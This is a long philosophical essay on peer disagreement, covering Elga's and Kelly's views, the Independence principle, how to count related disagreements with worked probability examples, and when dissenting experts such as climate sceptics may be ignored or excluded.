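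Elga's rule gives one explanation. If asked before dinner, you would have said that if your friend named a share larger than the bill, you would be the one who was right. Similarly, Elga says that if a weather forecaster he normally trusts announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. He thinks it reasonable to discount any opinion outside an appropriate range.

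Christensen's explanation, as Justin reports it, is that ordinary mistakes almost never produce such extreme disagreements, so something else has probably happened. Your friend may be joking, under the influence of a drug or settling a silly bet. You can be fairly sure that you aren't joking, but less sure that she isn't. This gives you a reason to prefer your figure, and the reason doesn't depend on your having done the sum correctly.

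Kelly has a simpler account. You know the total and that it is less than $450, which is such strong evidence against her answer that her good record makes almost no difference. He considers it an advantage that his view needs no story about jokes or bets.

Kelly's account is closer to how people think, but the example does little to undermine Independence. A share can't exceed the total, so you can reject $450 without relying on the calculation that produced $43. Your friend would presumably withdraw her answer once you showed her the total. When a dissenter has seen the supposedly decisive fact and still disagrees, calling her view absurd may only repeat that you think it is false.

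### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view concerns less extreme disagreements. Two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in a hypothesis. One reads it correctly and arrives at 0.2, and the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. Christensen calls them Right and Wrong. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. They would also end up at 0.5 if the evidence supported 0.8, so the evidence no longer seems to matter.

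To show how strange this is, Kelly imagines building a machine to help him forecast the weather. When the machine enters a certain state, rain follows 70% of the time, which is about how reliable he and his peers are. He would weigh the machine's state along with everything else he knew about the weather. A peer's forecast is just as good an indicator of rain, so it is hard to see why it should override everything else.

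Kelly calls his alternative the total evidence view. Right and Wrong now have the original evidence and the fact that one of them arrived at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. The two opinions are about equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so they move the reasonable credence towards 0.5, but the original evidence keeps it below that. Right should therefore move up somewhat and Wrong down a lot. As more peers give independent opinions, those opinions count for more, and with enough of them the original evidence hardly matters.

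Christensen replies that Right is not in the same position as a bystander. A bystander who has read the evidence correctly and then hears both opinions should stay below 0.5, because Right's agreement partly offsets Wrong's disagreement. But Right can't count her own opinion as a second opinion. If you do a sum and get 43, noticing that you got 43 gives you no further reason to believe it, but hearing that a reliable friend got 43 does give you one. Wrong's opinion is the only outside check Right has, so it should move her further than it moves the bystander.

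This is a good point about who may count which opinion, but it doesn't show that Right should move all the way to 0.5. For that, she must consider herself and Wrong equally likely to be correct, given that they disagree. She has to do so only if she isn't allowed to use her own reading of the evidence, so the argument for equal weight still depends on Independence.

Kelly thinks Right and Wrong were never equally justified, because Right has better grounds for her opinion *about* the evidence. When you believe something because you recognise that the evidence supports it, you are usually justified in thinking that it does. Someone who misreads the evidence has not recognised what it supports, even if he feels equally sure.

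But you get no signal when you misread evidence, as Kelly himself acknowledges. If Right and Wrong both follow his advice, each will conclude that the other made the mistake. Kelly can reply that people misapply every rule and that evidence can be good without persuading an opponent. If it had to persuade everyone, a sceptic who denied that anything is evidence for anything else could never lose an argument. That is a fair defence of his view as an account of which beliefs are reasonable, but the view is much less useful for deciding whether to discount a dissenter, because you would first need to know which of you had read the evidence correctly.

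### Lord's obituary and Justin's defence

Errol Lord's *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary* (2014) argues against using Independence to reach conciliationism. His criticism is easiest to follow with a case that Justin adapts from Kelly. Rory and Max, two editors, are peers in common historical knowledge. Over lunch, Rory mentions an article she has read about the plague of the 14th century, and Max says he doesn't believe the plague ever happened. He seems sober and alert.

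Christensen would let Rory discount Max on the grounds that he is probably joking or has a hidden motive. Lord accepts that she could reason this way, but he thinks her overwhelming evidence that the plague happened is a more direct reason to discount Max. Independence forbids her to use it. Lord argues that showing the principle allows *some* route to the right answer doesn't help if it also blocks a legitimate one. Justin counts Lord among the critics who hold that Independence sometimes gives wrong answers and that no suitably weakened version can replace it.

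Justin offers a weaker version anyway. He thinks you need to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. Rory and Max are peers in common historical knowledge, so Rory can't appeal to what everybody learns at school, but she can appeal to the article, which goes beyond that. In the copy-editing case, everything you might say about the text relies on the skill you share with your colleague, so you can't use any of it against her.

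This doesn't fully answer Lord. If Rory hadn't read the article, or if Max had read it too, she would have to go back to supposing that he was joking. Her right to reject his view shouldn't depend on which magazines they have read. Justin recognises the problem of the shared article and leaves open whether something Rory vividly remembers from school would count as independent evidence.

Justin's version handles a counterexample from Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) better than Christensen's does. A reliable source tells you that David is at a party and that Peter is usually wrong about where David is. At the party, Peter tells you that David stayed at home. You may obviously discount Peter, but your reason came from the same statement that convinced you David was there, so Independence as Christensen words it seems to forbid this.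 Moon adds an exception for such cases. Justin thinks his version doesn't need one, because the source's claim about Peter's reliability is separate from its claim about David, and Peter's disagreement calls only the claim about David into question.

Another critic, Jennifer Lackey, rejects general principles like Independence. She thinks you should weigh how well justified your belief is against how confident you are that the dissenter is a peer. Justin tests this with a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot points out that, at this altitude, they are at moderate risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the person noticing. Hypoxic pilots get such calculations right only half the time. If the calculation would deserve a credence of 0.99 when she is well, and the risk of hypoxia is 30%, her credence that they have enough fuel should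 be about 0.84. She can't dismiss the risk on the grounds that the 0.99 is strongly justified. The example counts against any view that would let her do so, but it involves a known cause of bad reasoning, and an ordinary dissenter gives you much less evidence that you have reasoned badly.

David Enoch defends the left-hand column of the table most directly. He argues that you can only start from your own beliefs, so you may count a disagreement as the other person's mistake. He recommends losing some confidence in the claim and in yourself, and more in the dissenter. Justin accuses him of double-counting, because a disagreement can show either that you may be wrong or that your peer is, but not both. That charge seems mistaken, because in the opening example you counted one denial only once, and it lowered both your credence in the claim, from 0.95 to 0.89, and the researcher's expected reliability,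 from 0.70 to 0.59. Elga's objection to Enoch is better, since three unchecked disagreements were enough to make the researcher look almost certainly unreliable. Enoch accepts that consequence because he thinks the alternative leads to scepticism about all our abilities. Justin answers that you can trust your abilities in general and still take seriously the evidence that somebody has made a mistake on this occasion.

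Conciliationism doesn't follow from Independence alone. Justin's version also requires that the two people are peers, that their opinions deserve equal weight, and that evidence about your reliability should change your belief about the claim itself. Giving a peer's opinion equal weight doesn't always mean taking an average. Christensen imagines having a credence of 0.92, already reduced to allow for his own mistakes, and learning that a peer who reasoned in much the same way has 0.91. He should become *more* confident, because she has confirmed his reasoning. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, found that the most obvious ways of turning equal weight into a formula break the rules of probability. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and you average your credences with a peer's on only two of them, because she is your peer only on those. If your credences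 in those two fall from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.15, and the other two stay at 0.2 each, the total is 0.85 when it should be 1. Adjusting the other two as well fixes this, so the problem is with the formula rather than with conciliating.

Justin concludes that philosophers have yet to settle whether evidence about your own reliability should change your first-order beliefs, but that if it should, the conciliatory view probably follows. That inference depends a good deal on whether someone can say exactly which reasoning a disagreement calls into question.

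### Marking in your own favour

Independence would matter less in practice if people could fairly judge a dispute they were part of. The evidence that they favour themselves is mostly indirect. For instance, a diner who compares track records from memory will plausibly recall more of the sums he got right than of those he got wrong. And if you use your own answers as the key, an equally good peer will look worse than you even when you mark honestly.

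Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation held different views about analytic truths depending on where they had trained. Analytic truths are statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", that are supposedly true by virtue of meaning alone. Almost all of those who trained at Oxford thought the distinction between these and other truths was important, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. He thought each group had been especially impressed by the arguments it heard in person from its own teachers.

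Kelly uses the example to warn against relying on the number of people who hold a view, but it also shows the danger of judging dissenters by your own reasoning. If philosophers at Oxford and Harvard marked down everyone whose argument about analytic truths seemed bad to them, each department would end up with a low opinion of the other, and both would be confident that they had judged the arguments on their merits. A better way to find out whether someone from the other university reasons badly would be to test them on a problem whose answer both departments accept.

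## Where does one disagreement end and another begin?

To test a philosopher from the rival university on questions outside your dispute, you need to know which questions the dispute covers. Someone who rejects analytic truths will probably also disagree with you about whether people can know anything without relying on experience, and about what makes two words mean the same. You could count this as one disagreement or three, and the count affects how you rate her. If you are right, three separate mistakes would be a reason to doubt her judgment, but anyone could make one mistake that leads to two others.

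Deciding which disputed claims belong together is the problem of individuating a disagreement. It arises all the time in politics and ethics, but hardly at all when you and a friend split a restaurant bill, because nothing else the two of you believe depends on whether each share is $35 or $40.

### Ann and Beth

Elga takes up the problem to answer an objection to his own position, the equal weight view. If that view is right and your clever, well-informed friends disagree about politics, you seem obliged to suspend judgment on almost everything controversial. He calls this objection the problem of spinelessness and replies that you have fewer peers than you think.

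If you and a friend get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, you can rate her by her record in arithmetic. But suppose Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum, disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also argued about whether souls exist, whether it is permissible to let some terminally ill infants go without treatment, and how central rights are to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too. So when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion and asks which of them would probably be right if they disagreed about it, she concludes that she would. Beth can conclude the same about herself. On Elga's definition, neither has to count the other as a peer on abortion, however intelligent and honest each thinks the other is.

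Elga asks you to imagine that you and a smart friend with opposite politics face a tricky political question that neither of you has considered. You don't yet know what you will conclude, but you probably already expect that if the two of you disagree, you will be right. If you think she has been wrong often enough on related questions, her disagreement should even make you more confident.

### Listening only to allies

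One objection is that this lets partisans dismiss each other. Most of the people Ann counts as peers on abortion will already share her outlook, so she will hear little disagreement that she has to respect. Elga considers the charge that his view recommends ignoring opponents. He replies that Ann should still listen to Beth's arguments with an open mind, and that his view concerns only how far the mere fact of Beth's disagreement should move her. He adds that few people agree with their political or philosophical allies about everything. A friend who differs from you a little on related issues may be almost as likely as you to be right about a new one. If so, you should move a fair way towards her view.

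The advice to keep an open mind is good but may be hard to follow. In an example from Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, disagree about evidence in their field. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his position or look for more evidence. Someone who has already decided that Beth is unreliable on abortion will probably not read her arguments carefully.

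Elga also applies his view to a person's past opinions. If you have recently lost or gained a religious faith, you will think your former self was wrong about a cluster of issues, and you should severely discount what you used to believe about related ones. Your former self would have discounted your present opinions for the same reason. Elga accepts that this mutual distrust may be inevitable. But the distrust establishes little, since both selves can reason this way and at most one of them is right.

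Other philosophers deny that Ann and Beth have so little in common. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* reports Sarah McGrath and Hilary Kornblith's reply that people who disagree about abortion agree that slavery and torturing innocent people for fun are wrong. The paper holds that this shared background is enough for them to count each other as peers on many moral issues.

That seems too quick. Almost everyone today condemns slavery, including people with poor judgment about hard moral questions, so Ann can learn little about Beth's judgment on those questions from the fact that Beth condemns it. Similarly, a mathematics student who can add may still be worse than you at calculus. The article's other example is better. It involves friends who disagree about the moral status of animals but agree on almost every other moral issue, presumably including some hard ones.

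### How much to set aside

A more basic objection is that Ann marks Beth down for being wrong about souls and rights, when Ann is no more entitled to assume she is right about those than about abortion. According to this objection, she should treat the whole cluster of questions as one compound issue and set aside her reasoning about all of it.

Elga answers that if Ann sets aside that much, there is no fact of the matter about what she thinks of Beth's judgment. He imagines that you know the singer Jennifer Lopez both from meeting her and from the tabloids. You can say what you think of her apart from what the tabloids say, but not apart from your beliefs that human beings have bodies and that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on them. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, etiquette and film criticism. But to infer anything from this about Beth's moral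 judgment, Ann would need a view about which abilities go with good moral judgment, and that view is part of the outlook she has set aside.

So Ann faces a dilemma. If she sets aside only the final claim, about abortion, she can easily dismiss Beth because of their other disagreements. If she sets aside everything connected with that claim, she has very little left by which to rate Beth or herself. Elga's rule requires her to set aside her reasoning about "the disputed issue", but it doesn't specify how much that issue includes. His treatment of Ann is also rather generous, because she can lower her rating of Beth if she defines the issue narrowly, but never has to raise it if she defines the issue broadly.

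Sherman, in *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, distinguishes two things Elga might mean and argues that neither lets Ann keep her full confidence. Elga may mean that Ann can't tell how credible Beth is. That is plausible, but being unable to rate someone's credibility is different from rating it at zero, and it would be just as reasonable to presume that people are your peers until you have evidence that they aren't. Or Elga may mean that Ann has to rely on some of her values to judge anybody, so she can't coherently doubt so many of them at once. Even then, Sherman says, Ann can ask why Beth went so far astray and she didn't. If she has no answer, she knows that people can be grossly mistaken about these matters and has no justification for thinking that the mistake isn't hers.

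### Vavova's answer

The philosopher Katia Vavova accepts that a wide bracket leaves little to go on and argues that it should. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014), she reuses the names Ann and Beth for two people who disagree with you about abortion, and adds a third, Clarisse. Ann agrees with you about every other moral matter, Beth disagrees with you about many of them, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees with you about all of them. Most people would find Ann's disagreement the most troubling and Clarisse's the least. Vavova explains that the more you and a dissenter disagree about, the more you have to set aside, and the less reason you can have to think that the dissenter is as likely as you to be right.

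You can lack a reason to count someone as a peer without having a reason to think they are a worse judge than you. Vavova illustrates this with a leaking office ceiling. You think an ice jam caused the leak, and all you know about the person who disagrees is that they are human. They might be a Californian who has never seen snow or someone from Wisconsin who has seen more of it than you, so you can't tell which of you is better placed to judge.

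What you should do in that position depends on how you read Independence. Christensen distinguishes a stricter version from a looser one, and Vavova discusses both at length. On the stricter version, you must revise your belief unless you have an independent reason to think you are better placed than the dissenter. On the looser one, you must revise it only if you have an independent reason to think the dissenter is at least as well placed as you.

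Vavova tests both versions on Zelda, an imaginary person who disagrees with you about everything. Once you set aside everything in dispute, you have no reasons left, so the stricter version requires you to give up nearly all your beliefs. In effect, you have to refute the sceptic before you can believe anything. Under the looser version, you don't have to revise anything. Vavova prefers it for that reason, and also because Zelda's disagreement is no less significant than Ann's under the stricter version.

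King holds that you need some reason to think yourself better placed than the dissenter, which is closer to the stricter version. This view worked in the model of two verdicts, where you could average two possible reliabilities, but with Zelda you have no figures to average. Most real opponents fall between these cases, and Vavova's argument becomes stronger the less support you have for any estimate of their reliability.

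Kieran Setiya worries that if there is no fact about how you should rate a dissenter, there may also be no fact about how confident you should be in the disputed claim, which seems no better than scepticism. Vavova replies that conciliationism is a theory about one kind of evidence, and that when it doesn't settle what you should believe, something else does. She compares it to the rule that your credence in an event should match its objective chance when you know the chance. If you don't know the chance of rain, you can't apply the rule, but it doesn't follow that you should have no opinion about the weather.

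This defends conciliationism but doesn't give Ann the advice she still needs. The view also has the awkward consequence that someone who disagrees with you about one moral question can oblige you to reconsider it, but the obligation fades if she starts disagreeing with you about twenty more. Vavova concedes that carrying on as before in such cases "smacks of a kind of epistemic narcissism", though she thinks the difference between an ordinary dissenter and a moral monster justifies treating them differently. She doesn't extend this permission to philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard and Peter Singer, who defend rival theories of ethics and should probably count each other as peers and suspend judgment about which theory is true.

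### When the standards of evidence are in dispute

The wide bracket removes the most when the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence. Philosophers call such disagreements deep. *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes two signs of one. The first is a ripple effect, where disagreement on one question comes with disagreement on many others: a young-earth creationist and a scientist who disagree about the age of the Earth also disagree about the origin of human beings. The second is that the dispute is fundamental, since the two soon find that they also disagree about whether carbon dating is reliable and whether to trust scientific institutions.

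Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, gives the example of Mia, a creationist who takes the Bible as evidence of supernatural events, and Pia, an atheist who thinks it has authority only on historical and anthropological matters. Each rejects the other's reasons because they presuppose something she denies. Ranalli says that such disagreements, unlike ordinary ones, are "not over one proposition but many", because accepting a worldview means accepting many propositions together. People with different worldviews may still agree on a good deal. He notes that a Christian and a naturalist might both accept that perception is reliable and that physical objects exist.

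If the dispute is between two packages of beliefs, you might try comparing them as wholes. Kirk Lougheed proposes that people in Mia and Pia's position should examine which worldview is the better theory by comparing their consistency, fit with scientific data, explanatory scope, simplicity and predictive power. Ranalli objects that almost nobody could meet this requirement, and he is surely right, since Pia would need to be competent in philosophy, history and biology to keep believing that the Earth is old.

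Vavova imagines someone who believes the world will end tomorrow because a clairvoyant read it in tea leaves. To judge this person's reliability independently, you would have to set aside both your belief that it won't and your views about what counts as good evidence for such a prediction. Vavova thinks that would leave you little or nothing to judge by. You would have even less if the person rejected induction, which is using past experience as a guide to the future.

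Asking the experts doesn't always help, because the two sides may disagree about who the experts are. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* reports Jason Decker and Daniel Groll's point that young-earth creationists regard their pastors as the experts on the age of the Earth. Some of these pastors hold that God planted the fossils as misleading evidence, so no fossil could count against their view. Decker and Groll conclude that a principle must be wrong if it denies you knowledge whenever you can't identify the experts by a check that both sides accept, not that biologists should suspend judgment. That supports Vavova's choice of the looser version of Independence, at least for cases like this one.

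Philosophers disagree about what makes a disagreement deep. Arroyo (2024) lists three accounts, which define it by a lack of common ground, by different hinge commitments (basic beliefs that a person's other inquiries depend on) or by conflicting principles about evidence. Melchior would abandon the notion, arguing that philosophers have been consulting their intuitions about a technical term as if it were an ordinary concept. A dispute can also be deep without being hopeless. Almagro, in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, points out that one side may persuade the other to adopt its standard, or each may improve its own after hearing the other's arguments. For someone rating a dissenter, whether the dispute is deep matters less than whether the two of them still accept some of the same tests.

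### One disagreement or five

An example shows how much depends on the way we count disagreements. Suppose you have a credence of 0.8 in each of five claims: the death penalty reduces murder, longer sentences reduce burglary, higher fines reduce speeding, publicising punishments reduces theft, and abolishing parole would reduce fraud. A criminologist denies all five. Before you heard her views, you thought it equally likely that she was right 80% of the time and that she was just guessing.

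A reliable person would deny one of these claims with probability 0.32 (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), and a guesser would deny it with probability 0.5. Each independent denial therefore multiplies the odds that she is reliable by 0.32/0.5, or 0.64. If you count one disagreement, the chance that she is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.39. If you count five, the odds fall to 0.64⁵, about 0.11 to 1, and the chance to 0.10. If she agrees with you instead, each independent agreement multiplies the odds by 0.68/0.5, or 1.36, and the right-hand column of the table shows the results.

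| Independent points counted | Chance she is reliable if she disagrees on all | Chance she is reliable if she agrees on all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The criminologist's five denials aren't independent, because all five of your claims rest largely on the premise that people who are about to commit a crime weigh the likely punishment. If she rejects this premise and draws the obvious conclusions, you could have predicted the other four denials from the first, whether she judged the premise well or guessed. You therefore learn almost nothing more about her from them, and the right figure is close to 0.39. It may be a little lower, because each claim also needs some support of its own (higher fines can't reduce speeding unless drivers know about them), and she may disagree with you about some of that too.

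Overcounting also makes people who agree with you look more reliable than the evidence supports. A colleague who shares your premise will agree with you on all five claims, and if you count five agreements, you will put the chance that he is reliable at 0.82, about eight times the criminologist's. But all you know is that he accepts one premise and she rejects it. Counting that as one agreement and one disagreement gives 0.58 for him and 0.39 for her.

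The criminologist can do the same calculation about you and, if her confidence and initial doubts match yours, get the same figures. An onlooker who had those doubts about both of you and no opinion on the claims would judge each of you less harshly than you judge each other. The onlooker should give each of you a 0.45 chance of being reliable after one disagreement and a 0.36 chance after five independent ones, because five disagreements show that you probably aren't both reliable but not which of you is unreliable.

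The example also puts numbers on Ann's dilemma. The falls to 0.39 and 0.10 both depend on your credence of 0.8 in the disputed claims. If you set aside your reasoning about all five and hold each at 0.5, a reliable person and a guesser are equally likely to deny them, so the chance that she is reliable stays at 0.5 however many she denies. You are then relying entirely on your initial 0.5, which is reasonable if you based it on her record on other questions. If you chose it because you had no idea, you still have very little basis for judging her reliability.

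Counting premises helps you judge how much someone's denials should affect your opinion of her on unrelated questions, such as whether her roof leaks. But on questions that depend on the disputed premise, she is only as reliable as the premise. Trusting a clairvoyante who reads tea leaves is only one mistake, for example, but someone who makes it will be unreliable on every question she settles that way.

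### Tracing claims to their premises

You can separate one disagreement from another by tracing each related claim that you and the dissenter dispute back to its premises. To do this, you can ask the dissenter which of her conclusions she would give up if she changed her mind about a particular premise, and count those conclusions as one disagreement. It also helps to ask this about your own conclusions, since you may have drawn several of them from a single doubtful assumption.

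Suppose Elga's Beth tells Ann that human beings have souls from conception, and that her views on abortion and on terminally ill infants both follow from this. Her view of rights has a separate source. Ann then has two disagreements with Beth rather than four. If Ann started with the same doubts and credences as in the table, the chance that Beth is reliable is 0.29. Counting the four claims separately would have made it 0.14.

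Tracing a disagreement to its source sometimes shows that it is about something else. In an example from Vavova, two people disagree about whether the death penalty is justified, but only because they disagree about whether it deters murderers. If they agree about what would justify a punishment, it would be a mistake for either to trust the other's moral judgment less. People can also agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Mill and Kant would both tell you not to kick puppies, Mill because it hurts the puppy and Kant because it corrupts your character. Such agreement is better evidence for the conclusion than agreement between people who started from the same principle.

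Once you have counted the premises, you can rate the dissenter on claims that don't depend on any of them. The criminologist's view of deterrence has no bearing on whether victims report most burglaries, whether a survey's sample was large enough or whether the murder rate rose last year. Suppose you check ten of her answers to questions like these and eight are right. If you leave out the disputed premise, as Independence requires, the chance that she is reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.87. If you reject Independence and count the premise once against her, the chance is 0.81. If you count all five claims against her, it is 0.42, so the miscount makes her look more likely to be guessing than reliable, despite her good record.

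The test questions should be as close to the disputed one as possible without relying on the disputed premises. It helps if someone who shares the dissenter's view accepts the list before you look at the dissenter's answers. The same procedure applies to AI researchers who disagree about several component questions of catastrophic risk, since one assumption may lie behind many of their answers. Occasionally, as with Zelda, you will find no usable test questions. You then have no independent rating of the dissenter, which is not the same as a low rating, and will have to judge her arguments without one.

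## When may a dissenting expert be left unanswered or excluded?

Nobody has time to judge every argument on its merits. A physicist who is sent designs for perpetual-motion machines will probably give the inventors' opinions no weight and leave most of their letters unanswered. If she edits a journal, she will reject their papers too. People call all three acts dismissal, but each needs a different justification.

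Giving an opinion no weight means judging the person who holds it to be unreliable. That judgment changes only your own beliefs, and you can reverse it later. Whether to answer the person is a separate decision about how to spend your time, and it depends partly on who else is listening. A geologist who gives a creationist's opinion no weight may still debate him on the radio for the sake of the listeners. Another geologist may take a rival's objection seriously but leave the reply to a colleague who knows the data better.

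Keeping a dissenting expert out of journals, panels or funding limits what other people can learn from him, including people who would have judged him differently. Even if he is probably wrong, excluding him is justified only if there is evidence that it would do the field more good than harm.

### Ignoring an argument you can't refute

Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that you can sometimes know an argument is misleading even though you have studied it, every step seems right and you can't find the flaw. Most people are in this position with trick proofs that 1 = 0 and with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. In another example, you have committed a murder and then learn that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. You still know that you did it, even though you can't explain the fingerprints and they might persuade a jury.

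Fantl thinks the same can be true of controversial claims, such as that vaccines don't cause autism. Clever people want to refute these claims, and some of their arguments will use methods that a layperson can't check. So even if you know such a claim is true, there could easily be an argument against it that looks flawless to you. That possibility doesn't destroy your knowledge. If it did, most people wouldn't know that things move, because Zeno's arguments against motion could look flawless to them. And if you do meet such an argument, you should have expected that it might exist, so your knowledge will often survive that too.

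In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), Fantl adds that you should act on what you know. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it, and if you know that an argument is misleading, you shouldn't let it change your mind. He concludes that you shouldn't be open-minded towards the argument. He means that you shouldn't be willing to lower your confidence even if you find every step compelling and can't find a flaw.

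The central step of Fantl's argument is that unsurprising evidence is weak, and a numerical example shows why. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.98 and you meet an argument against it that looks flawless to you. Assume that it was certain to look flawless if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the argument has a flaw, and how far you should lower your credence depends on how often you miss such flaws. A layperson who misses them 90% of the time should drop only to 0.978, while an expert who misses them 10% of the time should drop to 0.83. This is why Fantl holds that amateurs can sometimes ignore an argument that ought to worry an expert.

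The best reply is that if the layperson misses nine flaws in ten in arguments against the claim, she presumably misses as many in arguments for it. One supporting argument that looked flawless to her should then raise her credence from 0.5 to only 0.53. Her credence of 0.98 must have come from somewhere else, and on most scientific questions it came from experts.

Fantl can accept this, because he requires only that her knowledge rest on evidence she can assess. She can probably find out what doctors agree on about vaccines more easily than she can check a statistical argument against vaccines. But then she is entitled to ignore the argument because the doctors agree, and she loses that entitlement if they are divided or can't find the flaw either. Fantl concedes, in an exchange with the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, that an amateur who learns that an expert was also stumped may no longer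 know that the argument is misleading. His view therefore helps least when experts are judging one another.

Another worry is that people who wrongly think they know something will use the principle to ignore good arguments. Fantl answers that people can misapply any true principle. For example, it is safe to pull the trigger of an empty gun, even though some people wrongly think their guns are empty. This is fair, but you can check whether a gun is empty by opening it. Fantl admits that he says little about how to tell whether you know something, and that is usually what is at issue when experts disagree.

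In a review of the book, Gregory Stoutenburg accepts most of the reasoning that leads from knowledge to closed-mindedness, and thinks it leaves us to choose between dogmatism and scepticism about controversial claims. The choice is less stark if we think in credences, because the layperson who lowers their credence from 0.98 to 0.978 has responded to the argument and is still nearly certain.

Fantl also thinks you should often decline to answer an argument that you know is misleading. If you admit that nothing will change your mind, you will probably persuade nobody, and if you pretend to be open to persuasion, you deceive the other person. McCormick, in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that you can engage usefully with people who make such arguments without problematic deception, and that the spread of harmful false beliefs is a reason to do so. Fantl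 agrees that this is possible but thinks it takes a rare kind of charisma. His examples are mostly private conversations, such as one with a friend who believes a conspiracy theory, but when scientists answer a critic in public, the audience can benefit even if the critic learns nothing.

### When dissent harms science

In 2003, the *South African Medical Journal* announced that it would stop publishing certain dissenting views on AIDS, including the denial that HIV causes it. The South African government had used such views to justify limiting antiretroviral drugs. The editors accepted that dissent is usually good for science but thought the evidence was now so strong that printing and refuting these articles only took resources away from fighting the disease.

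Philosophers of science have tried to find a general test for dissent of this kind. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, begin with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a major United Nations climate report. The offer looks wrong, but they find it hard to say why. It rewarded only one kind of result, but scientists often aim for a particular result, and this can give their work useful direction. Although the offer also had a political motive, other non-scientific motives, such as a desire for money or fame, can spread researchers usefully over many approaches. Research done *solely* for money or politics would probably be harmful, but some climate sceptics are sincere, and it is very hard to prove that a person has no interest in the truth.

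Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick", a graph of northern-hemisphere temperatures over several centuries that turns sharply upwards in the twentieth. Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published it in 1998. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked it in two papers. According to Biddle and Leuschner, the first used an incorrect version of the data. In the second, McIntyre and McKitrick argued that the graph got its shape from the way Mann and his colleagues had centred their tree-ring data before reducing them to a few main patterns. Biddle and Leuschner answer that McIntyre and McKitrick made the shape disappear by treating the pattern that showed the warming as noise and discarding it.

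Climate scientists quickly rejected both papers, but a sympathetic article in the *Wall Street Journal* caught the attention of a congressman, Joe Barton. He demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and a history of his research, and later called hearings. Mann had to hire lawyers. A review by the National Academy of Sciences largely supported the graph, with high confidence for the past 400 years and less for earlier centuries. The reviewers also advised against the centring method that McIntyre and McKitrick had criticised, though they found it made little difference to the result. Biddle and Leuschner don't mention this, and they rely heavily on Mann's own book for their account of the dispute.

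Biddle and Leuschner argue that such attacks slow science because scientists have to keep answering objections they have already met, and others become afraid to state their conclusions firmly. As evidence of this fear, they cite studies which found that United Nations climate reports had underestimated carbon dioxide emissions and sea-level rise. They acknowledge that scientists' ordinary reluctance to raise false alarms could also explain the underestimates. They think it is sometimes reasonable to ignore baseless objections, but that climate scientists had a duty to answer these because think tanks and politicians were using them to delay legislation. A baseless objection may therefore need an answer more urgently than a reasonable one if it is being used this way.

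### Three accounts of harmful dissent

Biddle and Leuschner's account uses the idea of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A manufacturer needs more evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would do more harm. Mistakes in opposite directions can also hurt different people. If regulators wrongly conclude that a chemical is dangerous, its makers lose money (a producer risk), and if they wrongly conclude that it is safe, people fall ill (a public risk). On this account, dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge if it meets all four of these conditions:

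1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids producer risks at the cost of greater public risks.
4. Producer risks and public risks fall largely on different parties.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen, shows how the second and third conditions work. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, while no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which reduced the chance of a false alarm but made them more likely to miss a real danger. This choice also broke a panel of toxicologists' written rule to use animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested.

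Harm to knowledge is not itself one of the conditions, and Biddle and Leuschner use a contrasting case to explain how the conditions relate to it. A badly argued attack on Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative would be poor science, but it would hardly slow physics down, because no powerful group would gain by spreading it. Dissent that meets all four conditions does harm in societies like ours, where industries and think tanks have networks for spreading it, but they say it might do none in a society that regulated industry differently.

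In *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, Le Bihan and Amadi (2016) argue that severe consequences and political or financial agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be harmful. They regard these as contingent enabling factors, which contribute to the harm only in some circumstances. Across a wide range of circumstances, they think the difference is made by two other factors, that someone produces skewed research and that someone spreads it effectively to the public.

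Le Bihan and Amadi's account seems to explain the hockey-stick affair better, since McIntyre and McKitrick's papers did little damage until a newspaper and a congressman took them up. But it is harder to use as a rule for excluding people. An editor can check a manuscript for skewed methods but can't tell from it who will publicise the results. If publicity does much of the harm, it may also be better to respond to the publicity, for instance by answering journalists promptly and clearly, than to keep the paper out of a journal.

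Boaz Miller proposed a third account in 2021. Elliott's *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* reports that, on this account, dissent is inappropriate if it meets any of three conditions: it came from a politically illegitimate process, it distributes inductive risks unjustly, or it uses evidential thresholds outside an accepted range. An evidential threshold is the amount of evidence someone demands before accepting or rejecting a claim.

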